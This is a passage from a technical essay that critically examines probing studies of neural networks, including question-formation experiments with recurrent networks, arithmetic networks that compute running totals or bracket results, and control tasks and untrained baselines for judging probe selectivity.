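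A follow-up study, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), provides better evidence. It used GRUs without attention, trained on data that did include questions formed from sentences with a relative clause on the subject. The networks began 100% of new questions of this type with the main auxiliary when the training questions followed the hierarchy rule, and 100% with the first auxiliary when they followed the order rule. The architecture can therefore learn either rule, and its use of the order rule in the original experiment reflects a bias toward that rule.

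The probes and the behavioural tests may also have used different encodings. The encoder reads the task marker last, so a sentence can have one encoding when the network must copy it and another when the network must turn it into a question. McCoy and colleagues do not specify which marker the sentences carried when they trained the probes. If those sentences followed the networks' training mix, every sentence with a relative clause on its subject had the copying marker, and the probes were never trained on the encodings from which the networks produced the wrong first word.

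### Does the GRU with attention ignore word order?

The GRU with attention is the only architecture that strongly prefers the main auxiliary. It is also the only one whose encodings make the fourth word and the subject noun hard to decode. McCoy and colleagues note that all four GRU and LSTM architectures can encode the main auxiliary, so they suggest that the GRU with attention may generalize better because it can ignore information about order.

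However, this network also copies sentences, and it gets 97.5% of the test sentences exactly right. It could not do this without the fourth word and the subject noun, so either the encoding contains these words in a form that a linear probe misses, or they reach the decoder through attention. McCoy and colleagues did not examine attention because they wanted an analysis that would work for all six architectures.

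The SRN with attention shows how much information a decoder can get from the encoder's earlier hidden states. Probes of this network's final hidden state identify the main auxiliary only slightly better than chance. The first auxiliary cannot be readable there either, because it is the main auxiliary in about three quarters of the sentences. Yet the network reproduces 94% of the test sentences exactly, auxiliaries included. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the missing information might explain why this architecture does badly on the withheld questions. But the probe shows only that the final hidden state lacks the word in readable form, and the decoder also has access to all the earlier states.

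The attention mechanism in these networks suggests another explanation for the GRU. A linear layer computed the attention weights from the decoder's previous state and the previous output word. It did not use the encoder's hidden states, so it selected positions in the sentence regardless of which words were there. Since the subject noun is always the second word, the decoder can learn to attend to the second position when it needs the noun, and to the fourth when it needs the fourth word. The encoding does not have to store them.

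The main auxiliary is different because it can be the third, sixth or eighth word. Before the decoder produces its first word, its state is the encoding, and the start marker is the same for every sentence, so the encoding has to supply either the auxiliary or its position. The probe results for the GRU with attention are what one would expect if the encoding kept the words that are hard to find by position and attention retrieved the rest. McCoy and colleagues come close to this account when they write that the network seems to use its encoding only for information that is not easily available from word order. On this account, however, the network relies on order to find most of its words. One could test the account by training probes on the earlier hidden states or blocking attention to particular positions.

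The questions that the network produces also suggest that it has not abandoned order. McCoy and colleagues could analyse 65% of its outputs for the withheld questions as the input sentence with an auxiliary added at the front and at most one auxiliary deleted. Outputs with the second auxiliary at the front, which is the main one in these sentences, break down as follows:

| What happened to the auxiliaries inside the sentence | Example from "his newt who can giggle could swim" | Share of all outputs |
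|---|---|---|
| Second deleted, as the hierarchy rule requires | could his newt who can giggle swim | 3% |
| Neither deleted | could his newt who can giggle could swim | 21% |
| First deleted | could his newt who giggle could swim | 24% |

Children often leave both auxiliaries in place, an error compatible with the hierarchy rule. Deleting the first auxiliary while fronting the second is incompatible with that rule, and Crain and Nakayama never observed a child doing it in the 1987 experiments that McCoy and colleagues use for comparison. In training, the auxiliary that moved was always both the first and the main one. The networks seem to have learned to front the main auxiliary and delete the first. This fits every training question but mixes the two rules, which scoring only the first word does not detect.

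Finally, the suggested connection rests on very few cases. Among the four GRU and LSTM architectures, the one that stands out for its behaviour also stands out for its probe results. That would happen one time in four even if the two were unrelated. A stronger test would check whether, among the 100 networks of a single architecture, those with a less readable fourth word front the main auxiliary more often. McCoy and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

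### Nine architectures and a second task

In the follow-up, McCoy and colleagues dropped the probes and varied the architecture more widely. They distinguished the position-based mechanism of the first study, which they call location-based attention, from content-based attention, in which the weights also depend on the encoder's hidden state at each position. They trained 100 networks for each combination of recurrent unit and attention, on a language with agreement. The table gives the median share of withheld questions that began with the main auxiliary:

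| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | – | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The SRN without attention failed the ordinary test set, so its behaviour on the withheld questions is uninformative. The GRU with location-based attention again fronts the main auxiliary more often than the other one, but the GRU with content-based attention does the reverse. Attention therefore does not always favour the hierarchy rule. This result also complicates the idea that attention helps because the encoding no longer has to store information about order, since content-based attention could also remove that need. Nobody has reported probes of these encodings, so it is unknown whether it does.

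The contrast between GRUs and LSTMs led to an experiment that bears more directly on order. A GRU computes its new state as a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1, so the state stays between −1 and 1. An LSTM's cell state has no such limit. Its update is

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and g is the new content, between −1 and 1. Suppose that for one entry both gates stay at 1 and g stays at 0.9. The entry then grows by 0.9 with every word and reaches 9 after ten words, so it works as a counter. Counting words amounts to keeping track of their positions, which might make the order rule easier to learn.

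McCoy and colleagues built an LSTM without this ability by replacing the two gates with f/(f + i) and i/(f + i), which add up to 1. In the example both become one half. The entry then approaches 0.9 and barely changes after the first few words. They call this "squashing". They also built a GRU without squashing by giving it a separate gate for new content. With location-based attention, the medians were:

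| Recurrent unit | Without squashing | With squashing |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.54 | 0.78 (standard GRU) |
| LSTM | 0.05 (standard LSTM) | 0.43 |

Squashing raised the share of main auxiliaries in both cases. This is the best support in either study for the idea that networks do better on the withheld questions when they keep less information about order, because the researchers changed the network instead of comparing ready-made architectures. But squashing explains only part of the difference between the LSTM and the GRU, since the squashed LSTM still falls well short. The evidence is also indirect, because McCoy and colleagues did not check whether squashing made positions harder to read from the hidden states. As a side effect, squashing lowered the GRU's accuracy on test sentences from 99% to 77%.

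A second task showed that the GRU's preference for the main auxiliary is not a general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to change past-tense sentences to the present tense, for example "my zebra by the yaks swam" to "my zebra by the yaks swims". The verb should agree with its subject, "zebra", but a rule based on word order would make it agree with the most recent noun, "yaks", and produce "swim". The training sentences again fitted both rules. On sentences that distinguished them, every architecture that reads its input word by word made the verb agree with the most recent noun, and none reached a median score above 0.05. The GRU with location-based attention scored 0.00.

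Only one architecture in the study followed the hierarchy rule on both tasks, with medians of 0.99 for questions and 0.94 for tense. Its encoder receives the correct syntactic tree and, instead of reading from left to right, combines the vectors of neighbouring words and phrases until one vector represents the whole sentence. Its decoder works in reverse, expanding that vector into a tree. The model also got 69% of the withheld questions completely right, while the other architectures got close to none.

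Several variants show which parts of this design matter:

- With trees that always branched to the right, whatever the sentence, the medians fell to 0.05 for questions and 0.07 for tense.
- A sequential GRU that received the correct structure as brackets in its input and output scored 0.35 and 0.00.
- A tree-based encoder with an ordinary decoder, tested only on questions, scored 0.13.

The last variant further supports the conclusion from the probes. Its encoder builds the encoding along the correct tree, so hierarchy shapes the encoding by design, but the decoder still usually moves the first auxiliary to the front.

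McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require an architecture with built-in syntactic structure. Later work on transformers, the attention-based networks that include BERT, has weakened this conclusion. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers without built-in trees and varied the training data. On the tense task, most of these transformers learned the hierarchy rule once half of the training sentences had a relative clause on the subject.

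When Qin and colleagues removed all copying examples with a relative clause on the subject from the question task, none of 50 networks learned the hierarchy rule. When all the copying examples had such a clause, the networks strongly favoured that rule. In the 2018 networks, copying was probably why an encoding held a main auxiliary that the network did not front. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that copying can also influence which auxiliary a network fronts.

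In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) supplied no trees but gave transformers a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first and therefore suits phrases nested inside other phrases. Their best version assigned an average probability of 32% to the complete correct question, whereas earlier networks without trees had typically got none right. On a version of the tense task, however, it still preferred the rule based on the most recent noun, so a good result on questions does not guarantee a general preference for hierarchy.

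### What averages over random starts conceal

Medians such as 0.43 and 0.54 are hard to interpret because different behaviours could produce them. Each network might sometimes follow one rule and sometimes the other, or some networks might follow one rule and some the other. A network might also tend to begin questions with certain auxiliaries, wherever they stand in the statement. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, found this last behaviour in LSTMs and transformers trained on speech addressed to children. Overall, these networks followed the order rule more often. But for some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually began the question with the same one, whether it came first in the statement or belonged to the main clause.

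Networks with the same architecture also differ widely. In the 2018 study, most LSTMs with attention fronted the first auxiliary, but one almost always fronted the main auxiliary. In the follow-up, SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, although they differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Larger samples of transformers show that such differences can split networks into separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 networks from different seeds for each setting of the question task. In one setting, 10% of the training examples meant to influence the choice of rule favoured the hierarchy rule. Some networks scored 0% on the withheld questions and others 80% to 100%, so the average described neither group. The pattern also depended on the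 number of layers. With other training data, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and some scored 0%.

Qin and colleagues also measured accuracy on the withheld questions every 2,000 training steps. It settled at either 0% or 100% in some networks and swung up and down in others. For the networks that didn't settle, the rule they appeared to have learned depended partly on when training stopped, although their accuracy on familiar sentence types stayed stable throughout.

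Comparing averages can pair the encodings of one group of networks with the behaviour of another. If half the networks of an architecture followed one rule and half followed the other, average probe accuracy could not show whether the two halves encoded different things. Each network's probe results therefore have to be compared with its own results on the behavioural test.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using attention patterns instead of probes. They studied 79 question-forming transformers that differed essentially only in their random seed. Each transformer layer has several attention mechanisms, called heads. Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that, just before the question began, put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar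 sentences. In those sentences the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so the pattern alone does not favour either rule.

Even so, having such a head helped predict which rule a network would follow on the withheld questions. Of the 59 networks that had one, 76% followed the hierarchy rule, accounting for 85% of all the networks that did. This implies that about 8 of the 20 networks without such a head (40%) also followed the hierarchy rule.

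Li and colleagues then disabled the pattern by making these heads attend equally to all the words available to them, or by giving them their average pattern. Both changes shifted average accuracy on the withheld questions by less than one percentage point. Other parts of the network may have compensated, and Li and colleagues regard such negative results as weak evidence. Still, an internal feature can predict which rule a network follows without being necessary for following it. The same could be true of the unreadable fourth word in the GRU with attention. Even if it correlated with the hierarchy rule across many networks, one would have to change the information about order to find out whether that information affects the choice of auxiliary.

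## Telling two procedures apart in networks that do arithmetic

McCoy and colleagues probed their networks only after the last word. Such a probe can show what information the network encodes at that point, but it shows little about how the network computed it, because different procedures can produce the same information. Hupkes and colleagues therefore probed after every symbol. Their networks computed nested sums and differences such as (10 − (5 + 3)). For this task, one can write out each candidate procedure in full, including every intermediate value.

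### Networks that add and subtract

The expressions consist of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so the structure is never ambiguous. The network reads each number, operator and bracket as a separate word, so an expression with nine numbers is 33 words long. The hidden state has only 15 entries. After the last word, an output layer computes the network's answer as a weighted sum of these entries plus a constant.

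Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 SRNs and 20 GRUs on expressions with one, two, four, five and seven numbers, using 3,000 of each length. They tested the networks on every length from one to nine. Lengths three and six therefore required structures missing from the training data, and lengths eight and nine were also longer than any training example. Hupkes's *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020) added 20 LSTMs.

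The publications plot the task errors but do not list the values. The average error of the GRUs and LSTMs rises slowly with expression length and does not jump at the lengths missing from training. Three SRNs failed on expressions with only three numbers, and even the best SRN made larger errors than the average GRU or LSTM. Hupkes plots the mean absolute errors on a scale that ends at 10. For comparison, if all numbers are equally likely, a network that always answered 0 would be off by an average of about 14 on expressions with nine numbers. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that SRNs cannot find a general solution to the task, and they chose the best GRU for closer study.

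### A result for each bracket, or a running total

The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, it saves the current result and the operator before the bracket, then starts again from 0. When the bracket closes, it uses the saved operator to combine the saved result with the bracket's result.

The cumulative procedure adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, so it always has a running total. It also tracks a "mode", which determines whether to add or subtract the next number. A minus sign flips the mode and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves the current mode, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

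For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the values after each symbol are:

| | ( | 5 | − | ( | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive: bracket result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Cumulative: running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cumulative: mode | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |

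The recursive procedure sets 5 aside, works out 2 − 3 = −1 and adds 7 to get 6. When the outer bracket closes, it subtracts 6 from 5. Its results are 5, 2, −1, 6 and −1. The cumulative procedure subtracts 2 from 5 straight away, because the 2 is in a bracket that follows a minus sign. The next minus sign switches the mode to plus, so the procedure adds 3. When the inner bracket closes, the mode returns to minus, and the procedure subtracts 7. Its running totals are 5, 3, 6 and −1.

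The procedures also have to remember different things. After reading the 3, the recursive procedure has to remember the 5 and the minus sign that followed it, as well as the current result of −1. The cumulative procedure has to remember its total of 6, the current mode and the saved modes, but no earlier numbers.

Both procedures depend on nesting. Hupkes and colleagues compare (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)) with (8 + ((5 − 7) − 2)). The expressions are identical after the first operator, yet the cumulative procedure must add the final 2 in the first and subtract it in the second. In general, it subtracts a number within the scope of an odd number of minus signs. Ignoring the brackets in the worked example would give 5 − 2 − 3 + 7 = 7 instead of −1. Evidence for the cumulative procedure therefore does not show that a network disregards hierarchy. The procedures differ in whether the network computes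 a value for each phrase along the way.

### How well each procedure fitted

Hupkes and colleagues trained separate linear probes to predict the bracket result, the running total and the mode from the GRU's hidden state after every symbol. A probe for a numerical value outputs a single number as its prediction, so it has 15 weights and one constant.

The probes predicted the running total much better than the bracket result. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket result. The predictions therefore account for roughly 90% and 27% of the variation in the true values (the squared correlations). The probe for the mode was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% accurate on those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU follows a rough version of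 the cumulative procedure and is unlikely to follow a fully recursive one.

In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, an earlier version of the study, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) found that the probe's error for the running total was relatively high even when the expression was a single number. This is odd because the running total is then the answer, which the network's output layer computes as a weighted sum of the same hidden state. A linear probe could do the same if it only had to handle single numbers, but it has to use the same weights after every symbol of every expression. The network therefore probably does not store its total in the same format throughout.

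The true running total changes only when a number arrives, so its graph is a series of steps. The probe's predictions change at every symbol, including brackets and operators, and form a smoother curve. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the network takes in numbers more gradually than the cumulative procedure does.

That may be right, but the probe could produce some of the smoothness. The GRU updates its hidden state at every symbol, including brackets, and the probe's prediction stays constant only if those changes cancel out in its weighted sum. A network that added each number in one step could still produce a drifting prediction. Gradual addition would produce a more specific pattern, in which the prediction keeps moving towards the new total for several symbols after each number.

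### The trouble with right-branching expressions

The probes for the cumulative procedure did very well on left-branching expressions, such as ((((3 − 1) − −5) − 4) − 2), where all the nesting is on the left. They did poorly on right-branching expressions, such as (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 + −3)))), where it is on the right. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions.

The good results on left-branching expressions don't favour either procedure, because the bracket result and the running total are identical at every symbol. Ignoring the brackets would also give the same values. Like simple English questions, these expressions are consistent with rules that give different results on other inputs.

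Right-branching expressions do separate the two procedures. They should be easy for the cumulative procedure, which never needs a saved mode here because no number follows a closing bracket. In the example above, its running totals are 3, 7, 2, 1 and 4, so it reaches the answer before the first bracket closes. The recursive procedure has to hold 3, 4 and 5 in memory until then. If memory is the difficulty, the GRU's trouble with these expressions fits the recursive procedure, which Hupkes and colleagues reject.

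The researchers have changed their reading of this result. Veldhoen and colleagues considered it consistent with the cumulative procedure, because a long list of saved items is hard to handle. Hupkes and colleagues later considered it inconsistent, because right-branching expressions never require the saved modes. Both readings are possible because the procedure specifies what to store but not how hard it is to store or retrieve.

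In the 2020 thesis, Hupkes proposes a refinement in which the network starts saving modes only when a bracket follows a minus sign. Left-branching expressions then require hardly any memory. To test this, Hupkes trained probes to predict whether the current position lies within the scope of at least one minus sign, and how many brackets must close before that scope ends. Both probes worked well for nearly all the GRUs and LSTMs. In the best network of each type, one of the 15 units was enough to predict the scope almost perfectly, although the probe had spread its weight over several units.

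This supports the idea that the networks track minus signs, but it does not show that they save fewer modes. Suppose a network saved the mode at every opening bracket, as in the original procedure, and recorded each minus as 1 and each plus as 0. A linear probe could add the saved modes and the current one, and any total above 0 would mean that the position is within the scope of a minus sign.

The number of nested minus signs may also explain the poor fit. In a left-branching expression, each number lies within the scope of at most one minus sign. In a right-branching expression with nine numbers, the last number lies within the scope of every minus sign, an average of four if plus and minus are equally common. A network that kept a running total but became inaccurate after two or three nested minus signs would do well on most random expressions and badly on right-branching ones.

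### Overlapping values and a rival that nobody tested

Probing over time still gives much stronger evidence of which procedure a network follows than probing the final state alone. Both procedures end with the correct answer, and the network's output layer is a linear readout of that answer, so a probe of the final state would succeed whichever procedure the network followed. In the worked example, the two procedures give different intermediate results after 8 of the 13 symbols, so a probe at any of those points could help rule one out.

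Comparing procedures also helps address the worry that the probe, rather than the network, does the computing. The probes for the running total and the bracket result have the same form and size and receive the same hidden states, so a difference in their power cannot explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.52. Hupkes recommends such comparisons over relying on a single probe's accuracy. But such a comparison assumes that a probe could read both values equally easily if the network computed them.

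The correlation of 0.52 is not enough to show that the network computes bracket results, even in part, because those results are themselves correlated with the running total. The two values are equal whenever the current bracket contains every number read so far, which is the case after 5 of the 13 symbols in the worked example. At other points they are uncorrelated on average if plus and minus are equally common, because a bracket's result is then as likely to be subtracted from the total as added to it. The equal values alone would therefore let a probe predict bracket results fairly well from a network that stored only the running total. The correlation this would produce depends on the shapes of the expressions. It can be calculated without any network, and the 0.52 should be compared with it rather than with zero.

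The overlap cannot explain the 0.95, but a variant of the recursive procedure can. In this variant, the network works out each bracket separately and stores the result with the sign it will have in the whole expression. After the 3 in the worked example, it holds 5 from the outer bracket and +1 from the inner one, because the inner result of −1 follows a minus sign. The network combines these values only when the brackets close, but a linear probe can add them earlier and get the running total, 6. A linear probe would do poorly at recovering the bracket result of −1, because the stored value sometimes has the opposite sign.

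This hypothetical network would produce the pattern Hupkes and colleagues found, in which the running total is readable and the bracket results are much less so. It would also need to track the mode to choose the signs, and it would have to store more for right-branching expressions. The cumulative procedure fits the data better than the original recursive one, but the experiment did not test it against this alternative.

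A probe for the numbers set aside could distinguish the two procedures. After the 3, a network that follows the cumulative procedure has merged the 5 into its total of 6 and no longer needs it separately. A network that follows the other procedure must keep the 5 separate until the outer bracket closes. Recovering the 5 with a probe after the 3 would therefore be evidence against the cumulative procedure, though not decisive, because a network can retain a number it no longer needs.

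Testing whether the network uses the running total to reach its answer would require changing the total inside the network. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made a similar intervention in *Under the Hood*, where they changed the internal states of a language model and raised its accuracy. In the arithmetic task, the effect can be predicted exactly. If the GRU uses its running total, raising the total from 6 to 8 after the 3 should change the final answer from −1 to 1. If it uses the bracket result instead, raising that result from −1 to 1 should lower the answer to −3.

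## How much of the success belongs to the probe: control labels and untrained networks

In the arithmetic experiments, two probes of the same size predicted two different values, so neither had an advantage. Most properties have no competing value to compare against, so if a probe labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the network may have sorted words into nouns and verbs, or the probe may have memorised which words are nouns. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by training the same probe on meaningless labels and by giving it vectors from a network with random weights.

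### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew the labels from the real task's 45 tags, with common tags more likely. A word keeps its label in every sentence, so if "walrus" draws "adverb", its correct answer is always "adverb". Because the labels are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label, and it can only guess on words that were missing from its training set. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task.

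The vectors came from the first LSTM layer of ELMo, which reads sentences in both directions and gives each word its own vector. Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a multilayer probe, which passes the vector through a hidden layer of 1,000 units before computing its scores.

They also tried a harder task, finding the word on which a given word depends grammatically, as "my" depends on "walrus" in "my walrus can giggle". For the control version, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. Because the task involves pairs of words, the simplest probe is bilinear. It multiplies entries of one word's vector by entries of the other's and takes a weighted sum of the products.

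| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency | bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. The extra power therefore helped mainly with memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and left accuracy on the real ones at 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random entries during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably make multilayer probes more selective.

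The results for the dependency task are less clear-cut. Even among probes tuned for selectivity, one with two hidden layers found more of the real dependencies than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%). Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot access some information about syntactic trees.

Accuracy on random labels measures how much a probe can memorise, but a probe that can memorise may not do so on the real task. Selectivity therefore doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe and how much from the network. The multilayer probe with a selectivity of 4.5 may still have read a distinction between nouns and verbs that ELMo had learned, but its low selectivity makes its accuracy weak evidence of this.

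### Selectivity and the layers of ELMo

Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes for part of speech on both LSTM layers, and on an untrained LSTM layer that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The accuracy on random labels follows by subtraction:

| Vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
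| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes of the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes of the second, which are barely more accurate than probes of the untrained network. But probes of the second layer are clearly the most selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes of the first layer and of the untrained network rely on word identity, which is harder to read from the second layer.

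The second layer may represent parts of speech better, but its advantage in selectivity comes entirely from the random labels. Its accuracy is 0.6 points lower than the first layer's on the real labels and 6.0 points lower on the random ones. A layer would also gain selectivity if it encoded individual words less clearly while their parts of speech stayed equally readable. The higher selectivity therefore shows that word identity fades between the layers, but not that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer also has no such advantage with the bilinear probe for dependencies, whose selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

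Subtracting the control score can also hide a property that the vectors encode. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied control labels to 25 transformer language models and six languages. Its probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind it, such as "walk" for "walked". Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Linear probes identified the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of the English models, yet selectivity for the lexeme was close to zero at every depth. Linear probes were generally more selective than multilayer ones, as they were for ELMo.

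Near-zero selectivity is almost inevitable for lexemes, though Li and Subramani take it to mean that the probes relied mostly on surface correlations. A word form usually belongs to a single lexeme, so learning lexemes is nearly the same task as learning random labels, and a vector that identifies the word form is enough for both. Inflection differs because many words share each category, so a probe can apply what it learns from "walked" to "jumped".

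The same problem would arise with the question-forming networks. Belinkov observes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The main auxiliary, the fourth word and the subject noun are properties of a whole sentence, but the value of each is a single word. If every subject noun were given a random label, a probe that could identify the noun could learn the random label about as easily as the real one. Selectivity would then be near zero, however clearly the encoding recorded the noun.

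### Networks that nobody has trained

The untrained-network control keeps the real labels but probes a network that has learned nothing. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs of similar size on the same kind of text for several tasks, including translation, predicting words and reproducing the input sentence. They compared these with an LSTM whose weights were random and never trained.

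The probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech and supertag from the hidden state at that word. A supertag is one of 1,327 labels that specify how a word combines with the phrases around it. The supertag of a verb with an object, for example, records that the verb needs a noun phrase on each side.

Zhang and Bowman also varied how much data the probes received. The table compares the untrained LSTM with their bidirectional language model, which consists of two LSTMs trained on 63 million sentences, one to predict the next word and the other to predict the previous word. It shows results for the better LSTM layer in each case. The baseline ignores context and chooses each word's most frequent label.

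| Label | Probe training data | Most frequent label | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. An untrained LSTM still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, always in the same way. Zhang and Bowman proposed that a probe with enough examples can recognise these mixtures and memorise their labels. With 1% of the data, the probe's training set contains too few combinations, and the untrained network falls to the baseline or below.

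Zhang and Bowman tested the proposal by training probes to name a word some distance away from the current one. Every trained LSTM did worse on this task than the untrained ones. They conclude that the trained networks' success on tags does not come from probes that recover neighbouring words. The evidence is good but has a gap, because they used only words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in their Wall Street Journal text. This excludes "the", "of" and other very common words, which are strong clues to the grammar of the words beside them.

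Comparing trained and untrained networks isolates the effect of training, because the architecture, probe and labels stay the same, but it does not show which part of the training matters. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network also had random word vectors. With 1% of the data, probes on word vectors alone scored about 79% for the untrained network and 90% for the trained one, so around half of the 20-point gap on parts of speech exists before any LSTM layer has added context. Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer receives trained word vectors, so it gives a cleaner test of what the recurrent layers learned.

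Training does not always improve probe accuracy. With all the probe data, probes of LSTMs trained to reproduce their input scored at most 93.1% on parts of speech and 84.5% on supertags, slightly below probes of the untrained network. This matters for the question-forming networks because copying was one of their two tasks. McCoy and colleagues compared their probes with chance, not with untrained networks, so their results show that the main auxiliary can be decoded from many of the encodings, but not that training made it easier to decode.

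### Neighbouring words as an explanation

Kunz and Kuhlmann accept neither control as evidence of linguistic structure, because neither rules out their context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identity of nearby words. Random labels depend on the word itself, so they carry no information about its neighbours. An untrained network records neighbours, but a trained one could outperform it by keeping more useful information about the context, without representing any syntax.

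ELMo's vectors hold enough information about neighboring words for this to be a serious possibility. Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes identified the next or previous word 44% of the time from the first layer, 34% to 35% from the second, and 11% to 12% from ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context. These accuracies understate what a probe could use, because another form of the same word would often work just as well. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that parts of speech are easiest to read from low layers because those layers represent the adjacent words most clearly.

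A recent study of verb agreement shows why such simple explanations need their own baseline. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed language models at 19 points during training, which turns the comparison between trained and untrained networks into a curve. They measured decodability by selectivity. For agreement, a linear probe predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural from the vector of the last word before it. Each sentence had one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets is".

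The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 training steps, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. But a baseline that used only the identity of the last word reached 85%, so the network's contribution is closer to 8 percentage points than 26. The baseline may do this well because the intervening nouns in the test sentences always differ in number from the subject, so choosing the opposite number to the last noun's often gives the right verb.

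Selectivity alone would not reveal whether a probe relies on a simpler property of the input that predicts the same labels. Wang and colleagues tied their random labels to the last word, so their control measures how well a probe memorises arbitrary answers for that word. In these sentences, the link between "cabinets" and a singular verb is not arbitrary, and a probe can extend it to other plural nouns. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the vectors genuinely encode the target property, but that is too strong if such a simpler property exists.

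Raw accuracy also depends on the property being probed. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review that includes 147 probing studies, fitted a regression to their accuracy scores. Parts of speech and other lexical properties had a coefficient of +0.12, while hierarchical structure had −0.06. Knowing the word also helps most in predicting lexical properties, so their higher scores do not show that networks represent them better.

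### What an accurate network must already contain

Pimentel and colleagues proved that if no two sentences share an encoding, each encoding holds everything its sentence reveals about a property. For networks that meet this condition, no probe is needed to establish that the encoding contains the property.

The question-forming networks provide something more concrete than that assumption, because their decoders do recover the sentence. The GRU without attention produced 98.3% of its test outputs exactly, from the encoding alone. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns such an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty:

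H(Y | R) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

Here Y is a property such as the main auxiliary, R is the encoding, e is the error rate, K is the number of possible answers, and h(e) is the uncertainty about whether a given output is wrong. With e = 0.017 and four auxiliaries, the limit is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 bits. If the auxiliaries are equally common, Y has 2 bits of uncertainty, so the encoding must hold at least 1.85 bits of information about it. For the fourth word and the subject noun, the limit is about 0.2 bits.

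The LSTM without attention did even better, with 99.9% of its outputs exactly right, so nearly every word must have reached its decoder. This shows that the hidden state and the cell state together carried the words, but the probe read only the hidden state.

We already know, then, that these networks' encodings contain the main auxiliary and the fourth word, so a probe can add only how easy they are to read. But the SRN without attention reproduced just 0.1% of the test outputs. Its behaviour is little evidence that its encoding contains any particular word, so a successful probe does tell us something about what the encoding contains. The argument from behaviour also does not apply to networks with attention.

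### A weak probe or the best one

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a property and an encoding:

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

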